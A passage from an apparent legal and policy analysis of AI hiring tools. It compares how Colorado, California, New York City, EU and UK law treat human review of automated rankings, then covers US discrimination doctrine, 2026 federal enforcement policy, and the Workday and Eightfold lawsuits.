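| Authority and expertise | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
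| Enough time for the review | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Decision that went against the output | Listed, and also prevents the presumption | Prevents the presumption | Listed |

Two changes of wording between the August text and the adopted text could matter a good deal. First, the adopted presumption no longer seems to require that the decision match the output. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) doesn't mention a match either. In the law firm's account, it can be enough that the decision-maker reviewed the output, or that the employer used it to filter or narrow the information considered. Second, the August text referred to review by "the decision-maker", while the adopted text refers to review by "the Deployer", which is the employer as a whole. If a recruiter sees the scores and hides them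 from the hiring manager, the employer has still reviewed them. Hiding scores remains a good way to keep interview marks independent, but it may not keep the company outside the law.

The recorded first judgement would have suited an independent-first review very well, because the software could save the recruiter's rating with the time she entered it. The adopted list omits it, but such a record can still be useful. A rating saved before the score appeared, with a note about the applicant's payroll experience, is good evidence that the recruiter examined something other than the score. But a bare "invite", clicked in three seconds by someone who knows that the recommendation comes next, shows only the order of events. The adopted rule improves on the August version here because it concerns what the recruiter examined and not just when she clicked.

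### The hiring manager who saw the score

Staney describes a hiring example in Colorado's rule. A hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The score is still presumed to have influenced the choice, because the manager saw it "during the decision". The manager can probably rebut that presumption if there is evidence of the review. A manager who hires the first name on the ranked list and looks at nothing else cannot rebut it.

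The October draft contained a similar case about promotion. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus*, the presumption applied even if the manager interviewed everyone and read their files, and even if the tool sorted people from "strongest" to "weakest" without giving a number.

The employer must show that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and that she had the time reasonably necessary for that review, the authority to conduct it, and expertise in the subject. Staney also quotes another law firm, Fisher Phillips, on the rules: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

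At the payroll company, the answer to whether the ranking materially influenced the decision would differ among the 199 rejected applicants. The 170 whose files nobody opened have the clearest case for coverage, because the company has no review to show. The recruiter opened and rejected another 20 files. If she spent five minutes on each and noted what she found, the company has a fair chance of rebutting the presumption for those applicants. The cases of the nine finalists rejected after an interview are closest to the example of the hiring manager. A company that keeps evidence only about its finalists would therefore have evidence of human review for only 9 of the 199.

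Time is the weakest item on the list. An employer can show that a recruiter had an afternoon for 30 files, but not that she used it. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the 85% tool spent about 19 seconds on each application, and they set that pace themselves. Time is more useful as evidence that a recruiter didn't review the files. If she had ten minutes for 200 of them, she can't have done so.

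The presumption determines whether the tool is covered, and therefore what the employer owes to rejected applicants. Whether the employer unlawfully discriminated against anyone is a separate question.

### Overrides as evidence of independence

According to Staney, an employer can also support its rebuttal by showing that it "made a decision that was not consistent with the ADMT output" (ADMT is the law's abbreviation for automated decision-making technology). This makes some sense, because a manager who always follows the ranking may be rubber-stamping it, and departing from it at least shows that the manager did not follow it blindly.

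But a ranking can influence a decision that goes against it. Suppose a manager would have put an applicant first on the interviews alone. After seeing that the software ranked her ninth, he moves her down to third and hires someone the software ranked fourth. He has passed over the software's top three candidates, but he would have hired her if he had not seen the ranking.

Agreement with the ranking is even harder to interpret. In the earlier calculation, the manager with useful private information weighed his own evidence and still agreed with the ranking in 72% of pairs. The results alone would not distinguish those choices from the choices of a manager who followed the ranking without opening a file.

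The phrase can also be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, the inconsistent decision has to be the one about the applicant concerned. If the manager passes over the first-ranked applicant, the company can cite that decision in her case but not in the cases of the people whom the software ranked low and the company rejected. This result is reasonable, because the software recommended her and so did not cause her rejection. She could still bring a discrimination claim, but she may learn nothing about a decision that the manager's own bias could most easily have affected.

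On the broad reading, a company could cite its overall record of overrides as evidence that its managers think for themselves. This would reward overrides made only to build that record. A recruiter could produce one for every vacancy by swapping the tenth and eleventh applicants, which would lose only about 0.02 standard deviations in one of the ten shortlist places. An override target for managers choosing among finalists would do more harm, losing 0.30 standard deviations each time a manager with no useful information picks the fifth applicant over the first. What Hoffman and colleagues found about frequent overriders also gives employers a reason not to want a high override rate on record.

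A similar idea appeared in the rules for reviewing a decision after an applicant complains. Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a full reversal of the original decision indicates that the human review was meaningful. A review can also be meaningful without a reversal, and the draft gives an example in which a reviewer properly confirms a refusal of credit. According to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), participants at the public hearing on 26 October asked whether a review should be judged by its independence and quality or by whether it changes the outcome.

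The quality of a reviewer's decisions is a better standard than the number of decisions they reverse. The number of reversals is informative only if we know how many of the original decisions were wrong. Even then, if 5 of 100 rejections were mistakes, a reviewer who reverses 5 may have corrected all of the mistakes or none.

An employer can avoid the problem by treating overrides as weak evidence and relying on the rest of the list. For example, a note that the finalist found two of the three errors planted in a test payroll is evidence of independent review, whether or not the choice matched the ranking.

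### Objections from business and from privacy groups

The US Chamber of Commerce, the main American business federation, attacked the presumption while the October draft was still open for comment. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues that the requirement of a match confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw says that because the presumption also covers a trained reviewer who reaches the tool's conclusion on independent grounds, it penalises accuracy and gives employers less reason to have people review anything.

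The arithmetic supports the first half of this. If a tool and a reviewer each judge applicants correctly 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on 62.5% of applicants. If each is right 90% of the time, they agree on 82%. As both become more accurate, they agree more often, so an employer would have had to defend an honest review more often.

The second half of the Chamber's complaint is less convincing. A presumption determines who has to produce evidence, and only the employer has any. A rejected applicant cannot know whether the recruiter read her CV before or after seeing the score, or at all. Employers still have an incentive to review files properly, because they can use the review to rebut the presumption. The complaint has more force where the review is real but brief and nobody recorded it, which probably describes a lot of ordinary recruitment.

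Crenshaw asked the department to remove the match requirement and make the quality of the review the main test. The department seems to have removed the requirement, but in a way that widens the presumption. A recruiter who sees the score now starts out subject to the presumption, whether or not she agrees with the software.

The Chamber also wanted confirmation that fixed rules set by people, such as a pass mark, fall outside the law. Under the October draft, consistently applied cut-offs were already grounds for rebuttal. The payroll company's question about the certificate looks like this kind of cut-off, because the company chose the requirement and the software only checks the answer. Rejecting everyone with an AI score below 60 is different, because the software produced the score that the company's rule uses.

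Privacy and consumer groups objected that the proposed rules were too weak in places. In a joint comment, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, called the rules a positive step but warned that employers and other users of these tools could exploit some provisions to evade their duties. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let these users "continue to avoid responsibility".

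The employer writes the rebuttal evidence, keeps it and decides what goes in it. A form on which every recruiter ticks "I reviewed the full application" would produce 200 identical declarations with almost no effort. An investigator could check them against the software's logs, which may show whether anyone opened the file, but an applicant has no access to those logs.

Both objections have merit. The presumption burdens careful companies that keep poor records, and companies with good paperwork may avoid it even if they are careless.

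### Whether anyone will enforce the Colorado rules

The rules had been adopted but were not yet final in early December 2026. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general still had to issue a formal opinion, and the department then had to file the opinion and the rules with the Secretary of State. The rules become final twenty days after publication.

A lawsuit could delay enforcement for longer. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the earlier Colorado law in April 2026. Moore & Van Allen explain that xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask the court to block the new law. Staney dates the adoption to 19 November, which would put the deadline at 17 December. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court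 rules on xAI's motion, if xAI files one.

Even without the lawsuit, enforcement would probably start gently. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and Staney notes that employers get 60 days to fix a violation. The department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt, although Crenshaw objects that this statement isn't binding. Employers therefore have little to fear on 1 January, but the law still takes effect that day, and they can't later create evidence of a review that nobody recorded.

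### California's three conditions and New York's weights

California's rules on automated decisions start to apply on the same day as Colorado's law, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls their thresholds "vastly different". California's rules are part of the state's privacy regulations and bind only businesses that the California Consumer Privacy Act covers, mostly large companies or ones that handle a lot of personal data. They apply when technology replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

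The rules on automated decisions do not apply to a decision with human involvement, which requires a person to meet three conditions. She must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Under this test, the rules wouldn't apply to Colorado's hiring manager in the first place, so there would be no presumption to rebut, but they would still cover applicants whose files nobody opened. The first condition also excludes some people who look like reviewers. A recruiter who sees "71 out of 100" without knowing whether the software predicts performance, managers' approval or interest in the job can hardly know how to interpret the score.

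CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told Colorado that its threshold was significantly lower than California's and asked for a tighter one. California's is easier to apply because it depends on what the reviewer did, not on how much the score influenced her. But a recruiter can meet all three of California's conditions and still over-rely on the ranking. She may understand the score, read the file and have full authority, but look in the file for reasons to agree with the ranking.

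New York City has used a test based on weights since July 2023, when it began to enforce Local Law 144. The law requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. A tool is covered if it "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decisions, and the city's rules limit this to three situations:

- the employer relies solely on the tool's output
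- the output has more weight than any other single criterion
- the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

Suppose the payroll company chooses among its finalists using the ranker's score, a bookkeeping test and an interview. The law covers the ranker if the company weights these at 40%, 30% and 30%, but not if it weights them equally, even though the ranker's influence barely changes.

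Nominal weights can also misstate how much each score affects the total. If the ranker's scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and the interviewer's marks have a standard deviation of 6, equal weights give the ranker twice the influence. If nobody wrote down any weights, the manager may not know whether the score counted for more than the interview. The ranking's influence is easier to judge at the shortlisting stage, because the ranking alone determined which 170 files went unopened.

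Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and hardly anyone checks those decisions. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published audit broke the law, because it may not use such tools or may have concluded that the law doesn't cover them.

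In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Relying on complaints works poorly for this law because candidates who have received no notice don't know they have anything to complain about.

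### "Solely" automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The human role matters more under Article 22 than in New York or Colorado, where covered employers must meet certain duties. Under Article 22, an employer cannot make such a decision solely by automated means unless one of the exceptions applies.

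In their GDPR guidelines, European data protection authorities require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. They warn that a company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. They also reject a literal reading of "solely", under which almost any human step would make the right inapplicable.

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and passes the figure to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the number and that the lender made the decision. The Court reasoned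 that accepting this argument would leave a gap in people's protection, because the lender might not have the information needed to explain the score, and the agency that had it could say that it had decided nothing.

The case concerned credit, so applying it to hiring requires a small inference. When a vendor scores applicants for an employer, each can claim that the other made the decision. If the employer rejects nearly everyone with a low score, the vendor's scoring may count as the decision even though a recruiter clicks "reject".

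The Court set no percentage for "strongly". It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Chamber of Commerce objects to this kind of evidence from agreement in Colorado, but it is more persuasive here because it covers many decisions. One recruiter's agreement with one low score proves little, but 170 rejections in a row with no file opened are hard to explain unless the recruiter relied on the scores.

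The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. Ranking applicants by predicted performance is profiling, so the more a decision depends on the ranking, the harder it is for the employer to show that a person was meaningfully involved.

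The reform also now lets British employers make most significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards. Tighter restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An employer therefore has less to lose by admitting that its first sift is automated. The manager in the ICO's red, amber and green example would have trouble showing that his glance at the reds counts as meaningful involvement. More training wouldn't help much unless he also had time to open the files.

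### Oversight as a duty under the EU AI Act

Under the laws described so far, a person's involvement can exempt a decision from some or all of the rules. The EU AI Act instead requires human oversight, and providing it does not exempt the employer. The Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It makes an exception for tools that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but never for systems that profile people. A candidate ranker will therefore nearly always be high-risk, even if a manager interviews the candidates carefully.

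Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on a system. A separate article requires the employer to assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

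Of these provisions, only Article 14 names over-reliance as a problem. It requires that people be able to remain aware of over-reliance, but awareness may not do much to prevent it. In Wilson and colleagues' study, severe bias in the AI's recommendations swayed even participants who thought the recommendations were poor. A provider could meet the requirement with an on-screen warning, and the payroll recruiter could read it every morning and still accept the software's mistake about the German degree. Hiding the score until she has assessed the file would probably protect her judgement better, though the Act doesn't specifically require it.

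The table applies each test to two groups of applicants at the payroll company: the 170 whose files nobody opened, and the nine finalists whom the manager rejected after interviewing them and seeing their scores.

| Law | Test of the human role | 170 unread files | Nine finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027, enforcement on hold | Influence presumed if the employer reviewed the score; rebuttable by evidence of independent review, time, authority and expertise | Covered | Presumed covered, probably rebuttable |
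| California privacy regulations, from 1 January 2027 | Person understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | Covered | Not covered if all three conditions are met |
| New York City Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | Output is the only criterion, the heaviest one, or overrules the others | Covered | Depends on the weight of the score |
| GDPR Article 22, with the SCHUFA judgment of 2023 | Decision is solely automated, or another party draws strongly on the score | Covered | Not covered if the interviews really decided |
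| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in effect since February 2026 | No meaningful human involvement, considering the extent of profiling | Covered | Not covered if the manager's involvement was meaningful |
| EU AI Act, Article 14, from 2 December 2027 | Oversight required whoever makes the choice | Covered | Covered |

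## What reasons the employer owes the applicant and the court

Even when the law treats a hiring choice as a human one, the employer may have to explain it. In the United States, a private employer can usually reject an applicant without giving a reason. The reason matters if she files a discrimination charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. She normally has 180 days to file, or 300 where a state or local agency enforces a similar law. The company must then explain a choice it made months earlier, and it sometimes has a ranking on file that favours the person it rejected.

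### A reason and a pretext

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat people worse because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Managers seldom write down such a motive, so courts usually look for it by following the steps that the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973).

Suppose Carol, who is Black, is the payroll company's first-ranked finalist with a score of 86. The manager hires Dan, who is white and ranked fifth with 77. Carol begins by showing that she belongs to a protected group, applied and was qualified, and that the company rejected her and hired someone else, all of which is easy to show. The company must then give a legitimate reason, such as Dan's better interview. It needs some evidence that this was the reason, but it doesn't have to prove it. Carol can then try to show that the reason is a pretext, or cover,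 for discrimination. The burden of proving discrimination stays with her throughout. If the jury disbelieves the company, it may infer discrimination, but under *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993) it does not have to.

The ranking gives Carol some evidence. In *Ash v. Tyson Foods* (2006), the Supreme Court accepted that an applicant's superior qualifications can help show pretext, but lower courts often require a very wide gap, and nine points is not one. The company can also point out that if the ranker has a validity of 0.4, the first applicant has only about a 59% chance of outperforming the fifth. But it relied on the same scores to reject 170 people without opening their files, so it will have trouble persuading a jury that the scores mean little.

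The interview marks matter more. If Dan got 76 and Carol 64, his 12-point lead is more than the 9 points that would justify reversing the order when the interview is as valid as the score. If Dan got 66, the stated reason is true but weak. That does not prove pretext, because courts generally ask whether the employer honestly acted on its reason, not whether the choice was wise. Carol would have better evidence if she found a similar case that the manager treated differently. Suppose that two months earlier he hired a white first-ranked finalist whose interview mark was eight points below the fifth-ranked finalist's. The manager would then have to explain why he passed over Carol for a two-point gap but did not pass over that man for an eight-point gap.

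An employer also looks bad if it changes its reason. If the company told Carol in its rejection email that Dan had more experience, and its lawyers later say that he interviewed better, she can argue that the company is looking for a reason that will work. A recruiter who sends a standard phrase to every rejected finalist can create this problem without intending to mislead anyone.

Carol can also ask for the manager's earlier overrides. Suppose he has made 40 hires from ranked shortlists:

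| First-ranked finalist | Vacancies | Manager chose someone else | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| White | 28 | 7 | 25% |

If race played no part in the manager's 13 overrides, at least six would still involve a Black finalist about 12% of the time, so this record is less damning than it looks. With three times as many vacancies and the same rates, chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. Even then, the company could answer that the finalists differed in other ways. A manager's record therefore seldom settles a case alone, though it can support other evidence. It can also help the employer if the manager overrode the ranking just as readily when the first-ranked finalist was white.

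An honest mistake is a defence to this kind of claim. If the manager rejected Carol because an AI summary had left out her experience with year-end tax returns, his reason was wrong but not a pretext. The company would need to show that he read the summary before he chose and relied on it.

*Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent decisions which show that employers can defeat a discrimination claim before any court decides whether they used AI. Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy add that such a lawsuit can still raise questions about what the screening involved. A company that says "our recruiters review every application" may therefore have to defend that statement as well as the rejection.

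### When a neutral score excludes one group

For most rejected applicants, the employer's reason is that they scored too low. That reason is usually true, and the employer applied it to everyone, so applicants have little basis for claiming intentional discrimination. Adverse impact (lawyers call it disparate impact) is a separate claim that requires no proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991.

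The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of such a claim:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparity.

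People often begin the first step with the four-fifths comparison. In a 2023 EEOC example, which Mondaq's *EEOC's Guidance On Artificial Intelligence* repeats, 60% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants pass a personality test. The ratio is 0.5, well under the 0.8 threshold.

According to Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI*, the EEOC warned at the time that passing this comparison does not make an employer safe. Courts often use tests of statistical significance instead. If software passes 50% of 5,000 men and 45% of 5,000 women, the ratio of 0.9 passes the comparison, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a million times.

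An employer can't make up for a biased shortlist by balancing its final selections. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates passed a written test for promotion, compared with about 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and only 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this final result was no defence against claims by the people the test had excluded. So if the payroll ranker unfairly keeps women out of the top 30, the women among the 170 unread applicants may still have a claim even if the manager hires a woman.

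The second step is about validity. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact should have a study showing that the procedure relates to the job. The study can compare scores with later performance or show that a test samples the work itself. In some circumstances, the employer can rely on someone else's study of similar jobs. A vendor's evidence that its ranker predicts managers' approval would not meet this standard.

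The third step depends on what counts as "equally effective". Dropping the cognitive test from the six measures that Sackett and colleagues combined would probably reduce the disparity, but it lowers validity from 0.61 to 0.56. An applicant could offer the shorter combination as the alternative, and the employer could reply that it is less effective. Software may make this step easier for applicants. In its 2023 guidance, the EEOC noted that developers often produce several comparably effective versions of an algorithm, and that an employer might be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory one.

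### Watson and the manager's discretion

Adverse-impact analysis can apply even when a manager makes the final choice. Clara Watson, a Black employee of a bank in Fort Worth, sought four promotions, and each time the bank chose a white candidate. The bank had no precise criteria and relied on its supervisors' judgement. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the analysis can apply to subjective and discretionary decisions as well as to tests.

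Justice O'Connor's reasoning applies closely to modern rankings. If the law covered only objective tests, an employer could avoid a challenge by combining a test with an interview and not making the test decisive, while still giving the test almost as much weight as it liked.

Suppose the payroll company's software puts 18 men and 12 women in the top 30, and the recruiter picks eight of the men and two of the women. She has selected 44% of the men and 17% of the women, so the women's selection rate is about 0.38 times the men's. A gap this large could easily arise by chance in one vacancy but would be very unlikely to do so across ten similar vacancies, and a rejected woman could challenge the recruiter's discretion even if the ranking itself treated men and women alike.

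The applicant normally has to identify which practice caused the disparity. This is easier when the company keeps separate records of the software's ranking, the recruiter's picks and the manager's choice, because she can compare selection rates at each stage. When the parts of a decision cannot be separated, the 1991 amendment lets her challenge the whole process as one practice.

Discretion is also hard to challenge on behalf of a large group. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women claimed that the company let local managers discriminate over pay and promotion. The Supreme Court refused to let them sue as a class because the company left these decisions to thousands of managers, so the claims had no question in common. Software that scores everyone the same way can give applicants' claims a common question, which helps explain why applicants have sued a vendor.

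### Ricci and the discarded test

An employer that finds a disparity may want to discard the ranking. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had given its firefighters examinations for promotion. On the lieutenants' examination, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, as did 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. Black candidates passed at about 54% of the white rate, and Hispanic candidates at about 34% of it. All ten candidates eligible for the eight vacancies were white. The city threw out the results because it feared an adverse-impact lawsuit, and 18 firefighters, 17 of them white, sued for intentional discrimination.

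They won five to four. The Court held that an employer may discard results because of their racial pattern only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for adverse impact. The unequal pass rates weren't enough, because the city had little evidence that the examinations were unrelated to the job or that it had rejected an equally valid alternative.

If an employer sees seven men and three women on a shortlist and replaces one of the men because he is a man, the change may make the selection rates equal, but the man who was removed now has a discrimination claim. Since 1991, Title VII has also expressly forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex on employment-related tests.

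The Court in *Ricci* allowed employers to consider fairness while designing a test, before they give it. The payroll company should therefore try the ranker on old applications, check the selection rates, and correct or replace it before current applicants have rankings they could lose.

The motive behind an apparently neutral rule also matters. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. A company that reserves an interview place for people from unfamiliar occupations can answer this argument better if it wants to learn how shop managers do in payroll than if it chose those occupations for their racial make-up.

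### Federal policy in 2026

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the theory of adverse impact as far as possible. *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Paretti, 2025) describes an internal memo under which the EEOC planned to close almost all charges based only on adverse impact by 30 September 2025. The agency was expected to send the people who filed those charges letters that would let them sue on their own.

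The EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), which its chair signed on 4 June, makes this official policy. The agency will remove the theory from its investigations "to the maximum degree possible" and will neither start nor continue lawsuits that rely on it. It will give priority to intentional discrimination, which, depending on the facts, may include quotas, policies requiring a diverse slate of candidates, and scoring guides that take protected characteristics into account. An employer that overrides a ranking to diversify its shortlist therefore faces more federal attention than one whose ranking produces an unequal shortlist.

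Five days later the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its guidelines were unconstitutional because they pushed employers towards racial balancing. The Office's approach would make all three steps easier for employers. A practice would only need to rationally serve a valid business purpose, and tests and background checks would count as job-related unless the applicant showed otherwise. Ranking applicants by years of experience would probably pass that standard, although experience has a validity of only about 0.07. The 1978 requirement is much closer to what a careful employer would want to know anyway.

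*The Death of Disparate Impact?* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the DOJ opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling. Applicants and state agencies can still bring adverse-impact claims. *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Title VII Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (Mondaq) notes that the opinion does not cover age claims, which fall under a different statute.

On 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule rescinding the interpretive parts of the guidelines, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. In its agenda, the agency projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027. Employers could still be liable under Title VII, but they would lose the main official explanation of how to prove that a test is job-related.

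### State rules that still look at effects

California's civil rights regulations have applied expressly to "automated-decision systems" since 1 October 2025. They cover any computational process that makes or "facilitates" an employment decision, so they apply to a ranking even when a manager reads every file. The state's privacy regulations contain an exemption for human involvement, but it does not apply here.

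In a discrimination case under California's regulations, the authorities may consider whether the employer tested its system for bias, according to National Law Review. The test's quality, date and results also matter, as does the employer's response. If a test found a ratio of 0.6 and the employer changed nothing, the test could therefore hurt the employer more than it helps. The lack of a test also counts as evidence, so an employer cannot protect itself by not testing. California also requires employers to keep applications and other personnel records, including data from these systems, for four years.

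Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, and employers there must tell applicants when they use AI in recruitment, according to the National Law Review. The law also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, which could affect a ranker that scores applicants on the length of their commute. Connecticut's governor signed a broader law on automated employment decisions, SB 5, in May 2026, and its heaviest duties start in 2027.

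### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit by private applicants is the largest test so far of how adverse-impact law applies to hiring software. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform of Workday, an HR software company, and that every employer rejected him. He alleges that Workday's screening tools disadvantage applicants by race, age and disability. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), he claims that Workday is liable as the employers' agent, not as his prospective employer.

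In July 2024 a federal court in California let a claim against Workday proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated a traditional hiring function to its software. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. At that stage, the court assumed the allegations were true and decided only that they could support a claim. It did not rule that Workday was an agent, though some accounts say it did.

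The age claims have gone furthest. On 16 May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to sue together under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. It found that Mobley had met a low bar by alleging a common policy of using Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports. People have to join such a collective action individually, and those who had applied since 24 September 2020 had until 7 March 2026 to do so, according to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a notice from the applicants' lawyers.

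It is also disputed whether that Act lets applicants, and not just employees, claim adverse impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that it does not, in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019). Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that AARP, which represents older Americans, filed a brief supporting the applicants on this point.

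In June 2026 the court also let claims under California's discrimination law go forward, including claims by people who neither lived nor applied for jobs in the state. These plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran the screening from its California headquarters, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris. If that view lasts, California law could apply to a good deal of hiring elsewhere, since many software companies have their headquarters in the state.

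*Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the applicants asked in September for class status on race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday applied the same screening logic for all its customers, so one trial can establish whether it produced unequal results. On 10 November Workday asked the court to refuse. According to *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (Hoff, 2026), Workday argues that the applicants can't show that the tools affected them in the same way.

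*Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small news site that links to both filings, reports that Workday wants to break up the group bringing age discrimination claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them. It points out that each customer decides whether to switch on the three features at issue and how to configure them. It also argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decided whom to reject, so the court would have to examine its role job by job.

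That last argument is a strong one against a single trial for everyone, because if one recruiter opened every file and another rejected everybody below a cut-off, the software affected their decisions differently. It gives weaker support to the claim that the software did no harm, since a low score can keep an applicant from ever reaching the manager who supposedly decided.

Workday also says that applicants reported the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Those reports could look alike even if the feature were biased. If 5% of applicants normally get an interview and a biased tool cuts that to 2.5% for older people, it halves their chances, but the share who go without an interview rises only from 95% to 97.5%. Only records of who was scored, and with what result, could show the difference, and the applicants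 depend on Workday and its customers for those. According to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026), a scheduling order from the Northern District of California, the applicants asked in January for six more months because they considered Workday's production of evidence late or incomplete.

The court will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. It examines a collective action more closely at this second step than at the first (DWT, 2025), so Mobley's success under the first step's low standard in 2025 is weak evidence of how it will rule. If the court breaks up the group, its members could still bring individual claims, though few rejected applicants could afford to.

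### Eightfold and the score as a consumer report

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court on 20 January 2026, allege secrecy rather than bias. They say that Eightfold gathered personal data from outside their applications, gave each applicant a match score from 0 to 5, and let employers discard low scorers before anyone read their files. They argue that such a score is a "consumer report" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers credit files and background checks.

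If they are right, applicants would gain rights that discrimination law doesn't give them. The employer would need an applicant's permission to obtain her score, and would have to give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She could then dispute errors with Eightfold. The applicant whose German degree was misread could do this without having to show that the software disadvantaged any group. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* notes that the Act also provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. The total could be large for a vendor that scores millions of people.

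Eightfold denies the allegations. A spokesman told Reuters that the company uses only data that candidates provide or customers share and does not scrape social media (Jacobs, *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*). A federal consumer agency advised in 2024 that algorithmic hiring scores were likely to be consumer reports, but it later withdrew the guidance.

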